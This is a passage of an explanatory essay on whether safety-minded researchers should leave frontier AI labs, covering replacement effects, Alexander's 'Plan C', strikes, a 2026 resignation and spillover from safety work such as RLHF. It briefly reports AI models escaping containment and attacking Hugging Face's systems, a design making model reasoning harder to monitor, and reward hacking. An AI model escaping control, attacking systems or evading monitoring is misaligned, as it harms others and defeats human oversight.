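A rival might also respond by racing harder or by slowing down. Grace explored this with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to build powerful AI. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. If either builds, there is a probability p that everything is destroyed and both players lose ten. A player who builds alone has an expected payoff of 9 − 20p, compared with zero if neither builds. If the other player is building, building too has an expected payoff of −1 − 10p, and not building has a payoff of −10.

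With these payoffs, both players build if p is below 45%, and neither builds if it is above 90%. In between, each does best by copying the other, so a lab that visibly slowed down could give its rivals a reason to do the same. Grace stressed that the numbers were made up. They also give this argument little support, because the typical machine learning researcher in the survey Grace cited put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5 to 10%, and a player with that belief would build whatever the other did.

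Rivals abroad raise the same problem, since a norm among researchers in California may not spread to those in Beijing. Grace was more hopeful, noting that very different countries have barely pursued human cloning, though they never explicitly agreed not to. But human cloning has never promised the profits that AI does, so it is only a loose precedent, though an encouraging one.

Competition between labs complicates the claim that departures slow the whole frontier. Even if talent is scarce and the industry ends up a full researcher short, the leading lab may be able to pay the most for a replacement. The chain of replacements may then leave the vacancy at a company well behind it, and the best model in the world arrives almost on time. The frontier is delayed only if the leading lab can't fill its vacancies by paying more, or if its closest rivals are losing people too.

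## The view that staying does more good than leaving

Many people who fear advanced AI urge researchers who share that fear to stay at leading labs. Some of them think quitting barely slows progress. If a lab can fill its vacancies, a departure may change who works there more than how fast the lab advances. Others think labs would struggle to replace these researchers, and that the researchers should use that power from inside.

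### A less worried replacement

In an online exchange about quitting, one participant predicted that the average replacement would be slightly less competent than the person who left and much less aware of the risks. George's older colleague made the same argument about the keener chemist. The participant also guessed that if some of the worried researchers quit and everyone else stayed, AI would slow by 1% while the field's awareness of risk would fall by 10%. The participant offered no data for either number, but simple algebra shows the assumptions behind them.

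Suppose a share s of capabilities researchers worry seriously about AI risk, and a fraction f of those people quit. The labs refill every post, and a share u of the newcomers are worried too. With n for the net loss per departure and e for the sensitivity of progress to labour, as before, progress slows by

e × n × f × s

and the worried share of the workforce falls, as a proportion of its old level, by

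f × (1 − u)

If none of the newcomers are worried, a 10% fall in awareness means that one in ten worried researchers quit. With the values invented earlier, 0.3 for n and 0.5 for e, this would slow progress by 1% only if two thirds of all capabilities researchers were worried. If only a fifth are, the slowdown is 0.3%. If replacements are also only slightly less competent, as the participant assumes, so that n is 0.05, the slowdown is 0.05%, or a little over four hours in a year. Quitting would then slow progress even less than the participant guessed.

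The 10% is probably too high for the same number of departures. That figure is right only if newcomers have no worries at all, but the typical machine learning researcher in the survey Grace cited already saw some chance of extinction. It also omits what people do after they leave. Someone replied that staying should be compared with spending the same effort opposing the lab from outside, and thought that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had done more good by quitting than he could have by staying.

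The participant also imagined a much larger exodus taking place years earlier. In that scenario, the 2026 incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control would have happened about a year later, at labs that cared less about safety and disclosed less. A year is a long delay by the standards of this debate. People could agree that departures on that scale slow AI but disagree about whether the extra year is worth having less careful people in charge when it ends.

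The argument is strongest for safety posts. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, writes that many talented engineers want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so if a worried applicant turns down an alignment job, someone just as good but indifferent to existential risk will take it. Refusing the job would not slow OpenAI "one jot", but it could affect the safety research. Someone who cares about superintelligence might look for methods that will still work on much stronger models, while the indifferent replacement superficially fixes problems in existing ones. A researcher who plans training runs has fewer opportunities to act on her worries, so it matters less whether her successor shares them.

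This argument doesn't count against moving from capabilities to safety within the same lab. The researcher in the running example could still argue with her managers, perhaps from a better position. The argument applies to her only if she leaves for an outside institute or the bank.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Carlsmith made one of the fullest public cases for working inside a lab in November 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to join Anthropic and help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He thought that poorly chosen instructions might cause a catastrophe even if AI systems obeyed them, and that he was well suited to this work. He had also written about frontier development for years from outside the labs and wanted to see it first-hand.

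His more general reason was that frontier companies can do some useful things better than outsiders can, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. It can run alignment experiments on the strongest models and publish the results, show the public credible evidence of danger, and support regulation. He tentatively judged that these benefits outweigh the harm Anthropic does by intensifying the race and bringing dangerous AI closer. It seemed to him that the AI industry would be worse without Anthropic, though he noted that this comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would do instead. He was wary of any hope that depends on the company doing good in ways that would cripple its business.

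Carlsmith thought that, to a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever an organisation is already doing, but that some people's own work improves its direction enough to justify a job even at a harmful organisation. He therefore did not think the decision depended on whether Anthropic does more good than harm. This defence suits a safety researcher much better than a capabilities researcher, whose work is what might make the company harmful. Carlsmith was not leaving capabilities work, so his case is about the value of safety posts and has little bearing on the speed of AI progress.

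Carlsmith conceded a great deal to the other side. He put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thought no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. In his view, the only viable justification for trying is that someone else may build it anyway, which is the replacement argument applied to companies. One commenter thought the post read like a justification for turning the job down, and wanted him to work for an international treaty instead. Carlsmith had partly anticipated this objection. He supported restraints on AI development, but thought people inside a lab could promote them too, for instance by sharing evidence of danger.

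### "Against SURA"

In autumn 2026 Scott Alexander, who had worried in 2022 that campaigns would slow only the careful companies, took on the case for quitting directly in an essay called *Against SURA*. The acronym is his own and stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". As Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, quotes the definition in a reply of November 2026, it covers three demands:

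- Companies that take alignment seriously must stop, even if they expect the race to go on without them.
- Employees who take it seriously should quit, whether they work on capabilities or alignment, and even if they think their company is better than its rivals.
- Countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if other countries race ahead.

Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but doubts it will happen. His fallback is Plan C, which Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarises in *Contra Scott on SURA*. Under this plan, the companies that care most about alignment race to widen their lead. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last possible moment before less careful companies catch up.

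Under this plan, slowing a careful lab does harm. If lab A is again three months ahead of lab B and loses a month's progress because worried researchers quit, it has two months for safety work at the end instead of three. On this reasoning, the harder a worried researcher at a careful lab is to replace, the stronger the case for her to stay, even in capabilities work. Alexander's position is therefore very different from Halberstadt's, which is that nobody should expect a departure to slow anything.

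Much depends on whether Plan C would work. Alexander put the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%, and thought a really good version of Plan C had more than a 90% chance of success. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought it was wild to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. If Habryka is right, the lab in the example has sped up the race for an extra month that would help very little.

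Mowshowitz accepted part of the argument. He agreed that Plan A may well fail and that many of the good outcomes would then come through Plan C, which he called Alexander's strongest point. He also agreed that SURA would damage Plan C if everyone followed it. But he thought the effect of one more person following it was unclear, and on balance he expected sensible versions of SURA to help even Plan C. He also thought it obvious that resignations raise awareness. He entirely rejected the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway, much as most people would reject it from Glover's hired killer.

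Both could be right about their own case. If one of a hundred worried employees resigns and makes headlines, the lab still has ninety-nine people to argue for caution, but it has none if all hundred resign. Alexander is judging a policy for the whole group, while a researcher deciding whether to resign needs to know what happens if she alone leaves.

Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected instead that any group sure of its own good intentions can adopt Plan C, and that several groups doing so will race each other. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepted that those companies might fail to agree.

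Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In a better version, a lab stops its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes if no other lab follows. This would move researchers from capabilities to safety while avoiding the main objection to individual moves, which is that the lab will replace whoever leaves. Only rival labs could make up for the lost capability research, and the pause would end if they did.

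### Bargaining from inside

Researchers who stay can also make demands. In a later post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls good AI researchers "nearly irreplaceable" and values them at tens of millions of dollars each. He infers that a company facing a walkout by a dozen of its best people would want to negotiate, even if the law didn't require it. US labour law gives some protection to two employees acting together. They can't be fired for organising, or for striking over working conditions, which might include the size of a safety team or the automation of their own jobs. They could lose that protection by striking over something else, but Alexander expects a company would still hesitate to fire dozens of researchers at once.

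Alexander's main example is a design change that would make an AI system's reasoning harder to monitor. Suppose OpenAI's management says it must adopt the design before Anthropic does. Organised staff at OpenAI could ask their counterparts at Anthropic to strike if Anthropic adopts it, and then refuse to build it themselves. Neither company would then need to fear that the other would adopt it first. Alexander thinks negotiations between unions attract less antitrust scrutiny than negotiations between companies. He admits, though, that this example may be borderline legal and that other companies, such as Meta, could still adopt the design.

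His argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that quitting is pointless because good substitutes are waiting. If substitutes are waiting, a lab can replace strikers too. Both can be true only if a lab can replace one person at a time but not dozens at once, and Alexander does say that frontier researchers are hard to replace in large numbers. The evidence on how scarce they are comes later.

A strike would do little to slow AI directly. On the earlier figures, if a tenth of the industry's researchers stopped work for a month and nobody replaced them, the frontier would be delayed by about a day and a half. But the strikers' power comes from the harm to their own employer, which might lose half its researchers while its rivals kept working. A lab may therefore make concessions to keep people whose departure would hardly delay the frontier. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours attributes some past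 successes to companies' fear of losing staff. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he writes that companies worry their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, because that would make talent harder to hire and keep.

There is some evidence against relying on this view. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it accused of leaking information about its experiments with a harder-to-monitor design. Alexander thinks the accusations were probably false. Either way, the company was willing to lose three researchers, though safety staff may be easier to give up than the people who train its models.

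The threat to leave also needs to be credible, so bargaining works better when some people do quit. In his post, Alexander refers those who want to resign to a legal nonprofit and suggests that they first threaten to quit unless they get what they want. He advises everyone to act soon, because AI systems could start to make researchers obsolete as early as 2027.

### Bengio's call to leave

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern deep learning, gave the opposite advice in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on 8 October 2026. He addressed it to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work, the same people who should stay according to the composition argument.

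Bengio granted that researchers at AI companies had real reasons to stay, above all access to far more information and resources than the public has. But he thought safety teams were not slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Labs had given safety research a lower priority while continuing to work towards AI that improves itself. He also rejected the argument that a lab must win because its rivals would be worse. American companies make this argument about China and about one another, and he thought none of these companies, nor either country, was prepared to build AI safely.

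He spoke from experience about motivated reasoning. For years he had told himself that the catastrophic risks were remote and that others would fix them in time, because he wanted to continue the work he loved. Someone who stays to influence a lab might be making a similar mistake and would find it hard to notice.

Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. It had just received commitments of more than $200 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. The recruiting gave him an interest in researchers leaving the labs, but the funding weakens one objection to leaving, that safety researchers outside the labs lack the resources to do much. His case rests on what people could add to safety work elsewhere and on their refusal to take part in something dangerous, so it doesn't depend on their departure slowing the labs by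 more than a few minutes.

### The Coxon resignation

One of Bengio's examples was Jacob Coxon, a capabilities researcher much like the one in the running example. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. He announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his accusation that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought that people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, and that people at Anthropic had, but were locked in a race because they believed no rival would be as responsible. That belief is close to the reasoning behind Plan C.

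He had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop*. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported him within a day or so. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. Samuel Marks, another team leader, added that more senior employees were more concerned. Isaac and Conger report in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* that some staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google pressed executives to pause.

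Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, responded that week by telling employees that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post by paddo (2026), reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The post also says that Coxon's thread had 169 million views by 13 September. The day before, Amodei had published a 3,800-word essay saying that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. Altman and Elon Musk soon agreed with him.

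### How much to credit to one resignation

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least four earlier occasions since 2023 on which people more senior than Coxon had said much the same thing, so something besides the message must explain the response.

Lambert (2026) writes in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that a run of scientific breakthroughs and a breach by OpenAI's models had made people readier to listen than they were to earlier warnings. OpenAI disclosed in July that some of its models had escaped containment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The columnist Matthew Yglesias thought little of the resignation at first, but in *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I* (2026) he connects its rise to national news with the breach.

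The labs' employees had also spoken up already. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter had 1,224 signatures when it came out in July, and more than 1,300 by September. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers asked only for the means to slow AI, so people could sign even if they saw no need to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so by September they already supported having the means to slow down. After Coxon resigned, their chief executives began to say that the pace itself should fall.

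The timing and Amodei's remark about agreeing with Coxon both suggest that Coxon had something to do with this. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* calls him the tipping point in a preference cascade, in which people reveal opinions they had kept private once they see others doing so. One Anthropic employee wrote in a staff chat that Coxon "took the group chat public". But replaceability applies to whistleblowers too. If thousands of people were already close to speaking out, someone else's resignation might have set them off a few weeks later. Coxon's counterfactual impact may have been an earlier reaction, and perhaps a larger one, since he had given up money to speak and respected colleagues backed him.

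More resignations followed. In October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left and said that he was joining a parade of former colleagues. He may have left even if the others had stayed, because he had his own reasons, including a safety culture he thought inadequate. His departure therefore does not necessarily raise r, the average number of further departures that each departure causes.

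### Whether AI slowed down

Both companies did pause some training, but the pauses began before Coxon resigned. The companies were investigating the incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions, and Nolan attributes the pauses partly to the July letter. On the day Coxon resigned, however, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a much stronger model on 28 August.

By late September OpenAI had decided to scrap a model called Astra 6.1. In November, however, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #195*. Google also released new models. Later that month Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #194* that a November METR report on how quickly AI is speeding up AI research led many people to expect superintelligence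 sooner. Kokotajlo now expects the decisive acceleration to begin in 2027.

These releases can't settle the matter, because labs decide to train a model months before releasing it. A slowdown that began in September might not show until 2027. Since then, the companies' visible steps have mostly been preparation. OpenAI has published a measure of how its underlying models improve over time and suggested using it to set the pace, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*. It has also agreed to admit some outside evaluators. Amodei has written a second essay, on what legislation should contain, and Mowshowitz's *AI #197* mentions unilateral steps by Anthropic towards those ends. None of this is a clear slowdown at the frontier, and the companies still have strong reasons to keep going. Executives fear that an agreement to slow down would break antitrust law, and Chinese start-ups have competitive models.

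Anthropic also lost Coxon's labour, but the effect of that is very small. On the earlier figures, losing one average researcher would have put the frontier about four minutes behind by early December. Coxon worked on pretraining, which probably affects the pace more than most work does, but even if he counted for ten average researchers, the delay would be only 40 minutes. By comparison, if the public reaction led the leading labs to work 1% more slowly for one month, the frontier would be delayed by more than seven hours.

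Hardly any of that public effect came from Coxon's move out of capabilities work. If he had quietly transferred to one of Anthropic's safety teams, the company would have lost the same capabilities labour, but almost nobody would have heard of him.

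## Whether safety jobs at frontier labs add to capability work

If Coxon had transferred to a safety team, Anthropic would have kept his labour, and some of his work there might have ended up in its next model. The estimates so far leave this out by assuming that the researcher in the running example contributes nothing to capabilities after she joins her lab's safety team.

Critics think capabilities work benefits a lot from safety jobs at frontier labs. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Remmelt Ellen (2024) argues that techniques for inspecting and aligning models help engineers turn them into products, and that research on dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building new ones. Managers under commercial pressure can reassign safety staff to capabilities work. A lab that looks serious about safety also finds it easier to recruit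 idealistic capabilities researchers. Other critics add that a safety researcher's intentions matter little, because a lab will use any result that improves its models.

A member of 80,000 Hours' staff replied to Ellen that a job at a lab, even one outside safety, can be the best step for some people. Their dispute is about whether the jobs do more good than harm, which is a separate question from how they affect the pace of AI progress. Someone could accept all the mechanisms Ellen describes and still think the safety research was worth it.

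### From a safety team to the next model

Some of the spillover from safety work to capability work consists of software tools. When a safety team at OpenAI first applied RLHF to language models, in 2018 and 2019, it had to build a lot of software for training and scaling them, according to Paul Christiano, who worked there at the time. OpenAI was developing GPT-2 in parallel. Software that lets safety researchers run many experiments on a large model can also help others working on that model.

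Ideas spread even more easily than code. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) gives an example of how much a single idea can matter. For a few years, hardly anyone outside a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew that models do better when asked to reason step by step. Once the trick became public, labs trained their models to reason this way, which made them much more capable. The discovery didn't come from safety work, but a safety researcher who studies how models reason could easily make a similar one and mention it to a colleague.

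Safety work can also help a lab sell what it has already built. The philosophers Sterri and Skjelbred suggest in *Automation and Its Discontents* that RLHF and other alignment techniques have arguably been crucial to making AI reliable enough to succeed commercially. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) contains a possible example. Anthropic restricted access to its model Mythos because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In June 2026 Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards, although the US government ordered its suspension within days. If the safeguards made that release possible, the people who built them helped Anthropic earn revenue sooner, and that revenue helps pay for chips and researchers.

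A lab's reputation is harder to connect to any one employee. One commenter told Ellen that if a worried applicant turns down a safety job, the lab will use someone else to improve its image, with only slightly less success. That seems right for an ordinary hire. A famous researcher might attract more recruits, but many of them would otherwise have joined another frontier lab, so the industry as a whole gains only those who would have stayed out of capabilities work.

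Reassigning a safety researcher to capabilities work would partly undo her move. If managers call her back to help with a launch for two months a year, capabilities work recovers a sixth of her old labour. How often this happens is unclear. Ellen had heard third-hand that Google managers were making DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their time on Gemini models, but could not confirm it. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* quotes a warning from Mowshowitz that people who go into AI to help end up, by default, working mainly on capabilities. Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, reports avoiding such work there for five years, so resisting is at least possible.

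### How RLHF made chatbots useful

RLHF is the best-documented case of spillover, because a safety team developed it and it then went into a hugely successful product.

A language model fresh from its first stage of training predicts how a text is likely to continue. Asked a question, it may respond with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. OpenAI's Alignment team wanted models that did what users asked. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how the team retrained GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2020, in three steps:

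1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer.
3. The retrained GPT-3 answered about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted GPT-3 towards answers with higher scores.

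The team called the result InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the answers of a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3's 85% of the time. The reinforcement learning for this larger version took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues judged RLHF more effective at making models helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size.

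The contractors were judging answers to the sort of prompts OpenAI's customers sent, so their judgments don't show that the team advanced AI as much as a hundredfold increase in size would have. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, though the team recovered most of the loss by changing the training. RLHF seems to have made existing abilities easier to use more than it added new ones. It also had safety benefits. On tasks where the answer should have come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3.

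OpenAI used the same method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train ChatGPT, which it launched in November 2022. By January ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and analysts at the bank UBS could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster. If RLHF sped up AI progress by a large amount, it probably did so through ChatGPT's success, which drew money and competitors into the field.

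### Christiano's defence and the reply

Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI and co-authored InstructGPT, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought that imitating good answers, the first of the three steps, worked nearly as well on its own. He also argued that the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that someone else would have developed it. He expected incidental gains from safety research to be a small part of all progress, because safety researchers are few, they aren't trying to speed AI up, and extra effort in the field has diminishing returns.

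Oliver Habryka replied that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to its chat format, its easy access and the public's ignorance of how good language models had already become. He pointed to two OpenAI models from 2022, one trained on good answers without RLHF and the other trained with RLHF, and thought the difference between them was modest. One user found the model without RLHF unimpressive in conversation and thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out. But OpenAI might have changed other things between the two models, including the data, so neither impression shows the effect of RLHF alone.

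Habryka saw better evidence in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which appeared early in 2023 and soon became notorious for hostile replies. One outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney only on example conversations. If that guess was right, the next best method had produced something Habryka considered commercially unviable, which would be a serious problem for Christiano's claim about imitation.

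Habryka's and Christiano's estimates of the damage were closer than their argument suggests. Habryka thought ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, out of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. Christiano was willing to accept that figure, and estimated that a lasting 2 to 5% rise in investment might bring advanced AI forward by one to two weeks. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. Habryka thought each extra dollar would speed up AI three to five times as much as an average dollar of AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards general AI. By Christiano's conversion from investment to time, that would be three to ten weeks. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

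Safety researchers were responsible for only part of ChatGPT's effect, since some of it came from the chat format and the underlying model, and someone else might have developed RLHF a little later. Habryka doubted that this would have happened soon, because the only other capabilities-focused lab to set up its own RLHF system before ChatGPT was Anthropic, which had many of the same people. Christiano thought John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and Schulman was also partly motivated by safety. Christiano's wild guess was that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including some on early language models, had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. That is a small share of the total, but hundreds of times the 16 minutes a year that a typical departure might delay the frontier.

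*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replies that Christiano relied too much on other people making the same discoveries. Before ChatGPT there were few researchers at the leading edge and little market pressure on them, so an idea that looked obvious could go unused for years. If every alignment researcher dismissed a small acceleration, the accelerations would add up. The essay also argues that a small acceleration now can have large effects later, because progress compounds.

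A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind showed that compounding alone does not have this effect. Suppose capability, C, grows in proportion to its current level, so that dC/dt = kC. A discovery that multiplies C by 1 + a then brings every later level forward by

ln(1 + a) / k

If capability doubles every year, a 1% jump saves about five days, whether it happens early or late. The time saved stays the same even as the difference in capability grows.

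Early gains would matter more if growth became faster as AI improved. For example, if dC/dt = kC², capability would become infinite on a particular date, and a 1% jump would shorten the wait by about 1%, which is 36 days if the date is ten years away but less than four if it is one year away. People who expect AI systems to speed up AI research have some reason to prefer this kind of model, though the essay did not include one and its graph was only illustrative.

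In a comment on the essay, Christiano argued that part of any acceleration disappears later. If AI looks a year more advanced today, he thought, dangerous AI might arrive only half a year sooner, because chip production, investment and the training of new researchers can't speed up as much. Someone from AI Impacts, a research group, replied that a preliminary look at past technologies had found no sign that progress slowed after large advances, though the group had little data and had done no rigorous statistics. If Christiano is right, leaving capabilities work should also have less benefit, since part of any delay would disappear in the same way.

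### Safety tests that reward stronger models

RLHF could have been an unusual case. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues looked for signs of a wider overlap by checking whether models that did well on safety tests were simply the more capable ones. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capabilities score for each model, using principal component analysis, which finds the combination of test results on which the models differ most. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking by capability. In the table, a higher test score always means a safer model.

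| Test | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising strong AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
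| WMDP, biology part | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The first four safety tests correlated more closely with general capability than ordinary capability tests did with each other, which was 67.5% on average. About half of the safety tests in the study were closely correlated with capability. A lab could therefore train a bigger model, report better scores and present this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". They also thought that people often count a paper as safety research because a safety team wrote it, even if the same paper would be seen as ordinary capabilities research had someone else written it.

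These correlations do not measure how much a safety team contributes to capability work. They show that more capable models get higher scores on TruthfulQA, but not that work on truthfulness makes a model more capable. A negative correlation does not rule out spillover either, since a lab could use a test of dangerous biological knowledge to improve its model's knowledge of biology. The study also left out areas without established tests, including transparency, which covers much of what interpretability researchers do.

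The study shows that a team's name is a poor guide to what its members contribute. If the researcher's new team works on raising a score that would rise with model size anyway, she may add little to safety, whatever she adds to capability.

### What safety teams take from the rest of the lab

Safety work can also slow a lab down, because it uses staff and computing power that might otherwise go to capabilities. But safety staff are a small share of the workforce. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, compared investment in safety roles at leading AI companies to a rounding error. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, though the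 count may not have used the same definition of safety work at each company.

Even a rough count helps bound ordinary spillover. If each of the 373 added a fifth as much to capability as a capabilities researcher does, together they would match about 75 such researchers, or 1.5% of the 5,000 researchers' worth of capability labour assumed in earlier examples. This supports Christiano's view that incidental gains are a small part of progress, as long as safety teams rarely produce something as useful for capabilities as RLHF.

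Publications are a poor guide to how labs divide their effort between safety and capabilities. Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to sort the titles of 378 publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind up to 2025. The safety share had risen at OpenAI, risen slightly at DeepMind and fallen at Anthropic, but the analysis missed many Anthropic safety posts that appeared on a separate site. One commenter also pointed out that frontier labs rarely publish the work that makes their best models more capable, so the safety share of their publications is weak evidence of the safety share of all their research.

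Computing power may matter more than headcount. If a lab's chips are always busy, a safety experiment delays a capabilities experiment, whoever runs it. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to research on aligning superintelligence. Keeping that promise might have diverted more resources from capabilities work than the research team's salaries did, but critics say OpenAI did not give the team its promised share.

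Safety staff can also hold up a release, as the restrictions on Mythos suggest. But the lab may keep using the model internally, and capabilities researchers can start on the next one. A late release costs the lab revenue and lets rivals catch up, but it delays the frontier only if later models depend on that revenue or on what the lab would have learned from customers. Pauses in training, like those at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, delay the frontier more directly.

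How often safety teams delay releases depends on who has the final say. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's leaders could overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and that it was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain dangers. A new safety team member can therefore expect to influence some delays but not to impose one.

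### Gao's pledge

Leo Gao proposed in 2026 that safety employees at labs sign a pledge to limit how much they help capabilities work. Signers would promise not to work on capabilities and to take on a project, even one the lab called safety, only if they thought it did more good than harm. They would also promise to resist the lure of the promotions and respect that capabilities work can bring. After some discussion, Gao added a promise to keep in touch with safety experts outside the labs who could criticise their plans.

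Gao had been following roughly these rules at OpenAI without a formal pledge. The rules excluded improving RLHF, training models to be helpful, honest and harmless assistants, and working on the document that specifies how OpenAI's models should behave. Gao did study RLHF, but mainly how it fails when a model learns to get high scores from the reward model without giving better answers.

One critic of Gao's pledge objected that future alignment methods will be like RLHF, useful for both safety and capability, so people who refuse to improve capabilities will have little influence on safety. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* had similarly argued that anyone working out how to align a general AI has to learn something about how to build one, so avoiding all spillover means avoiding the most promising research. Another participant in the discussion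 preferred to weigh the harm from spillover against a project's benefits and choose whichever project did the most good overall. But people tend to underestimate the harm their own work does, and a firm rule leaves less room for that mistake.

Secrecy is another way to limit spillover, but it has drawbacks too. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies alignment, decided to keep most of its new research private by default. Someone familiar with the policy later thought it was too cautious, because there was little evidence that sharing ideas with other alignment researchers would have helped OpenAI. Holding an idea back only until someone else publishes it may have fewer drawbacks. A commenter on *I Would Have Solved Alignment* does this with ideas that anyone building general AI would need to discover anyway.

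The pledge can achieve only so much, because other people can do the work that signers decline. Gao declined to improve RLHF, but other people at OpenAI improved it. The pledge would do more if most of a lab's safety staff signed it, or if it kept a signer with rare skills from returning to capabilities work during a busy launch.

### A balance sheet for one internal move

Suppose the researcher moves to her lab's safety team, and the net loss to capabilities work is 0.3 of her old output, as before. Suppose also that her safety work adds 0.2 times as much to capability as her old job did. The safety team would otherwise have hired someone else, so suppose half of this spillover would have happened without her. Her move then adds 0.1 of her old output to capability through spillover.

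She also answers questions from her old team, which adds another 0.05 to capabilities work. Her experiments take more computing power from capabilities researchers than the other candidate's would have, which reduces capabilities work by 0.02. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones.

| Effect of the move | Capability labour | Frontier after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Old job, after hiring adjusts | −0.30 | 16 minutes later |
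| Spillover from her safety work | +0.10 | 5 minutes earlier |
| Help to former colleagues | +0.05 | 3 minutes earlier |
| Computing power she uses | −0.02 | 1 minute later |
| Total | −0.17 | 9 minutes later |

On these figures, a little over half of the original slowdown remains. The total reaches zero when s is 0.54, meaning that her safety job would add more than half as much to capability as her old one. Few safety jobs seem likely to add that much, although a job improving RLHF might for someone who used to train models.

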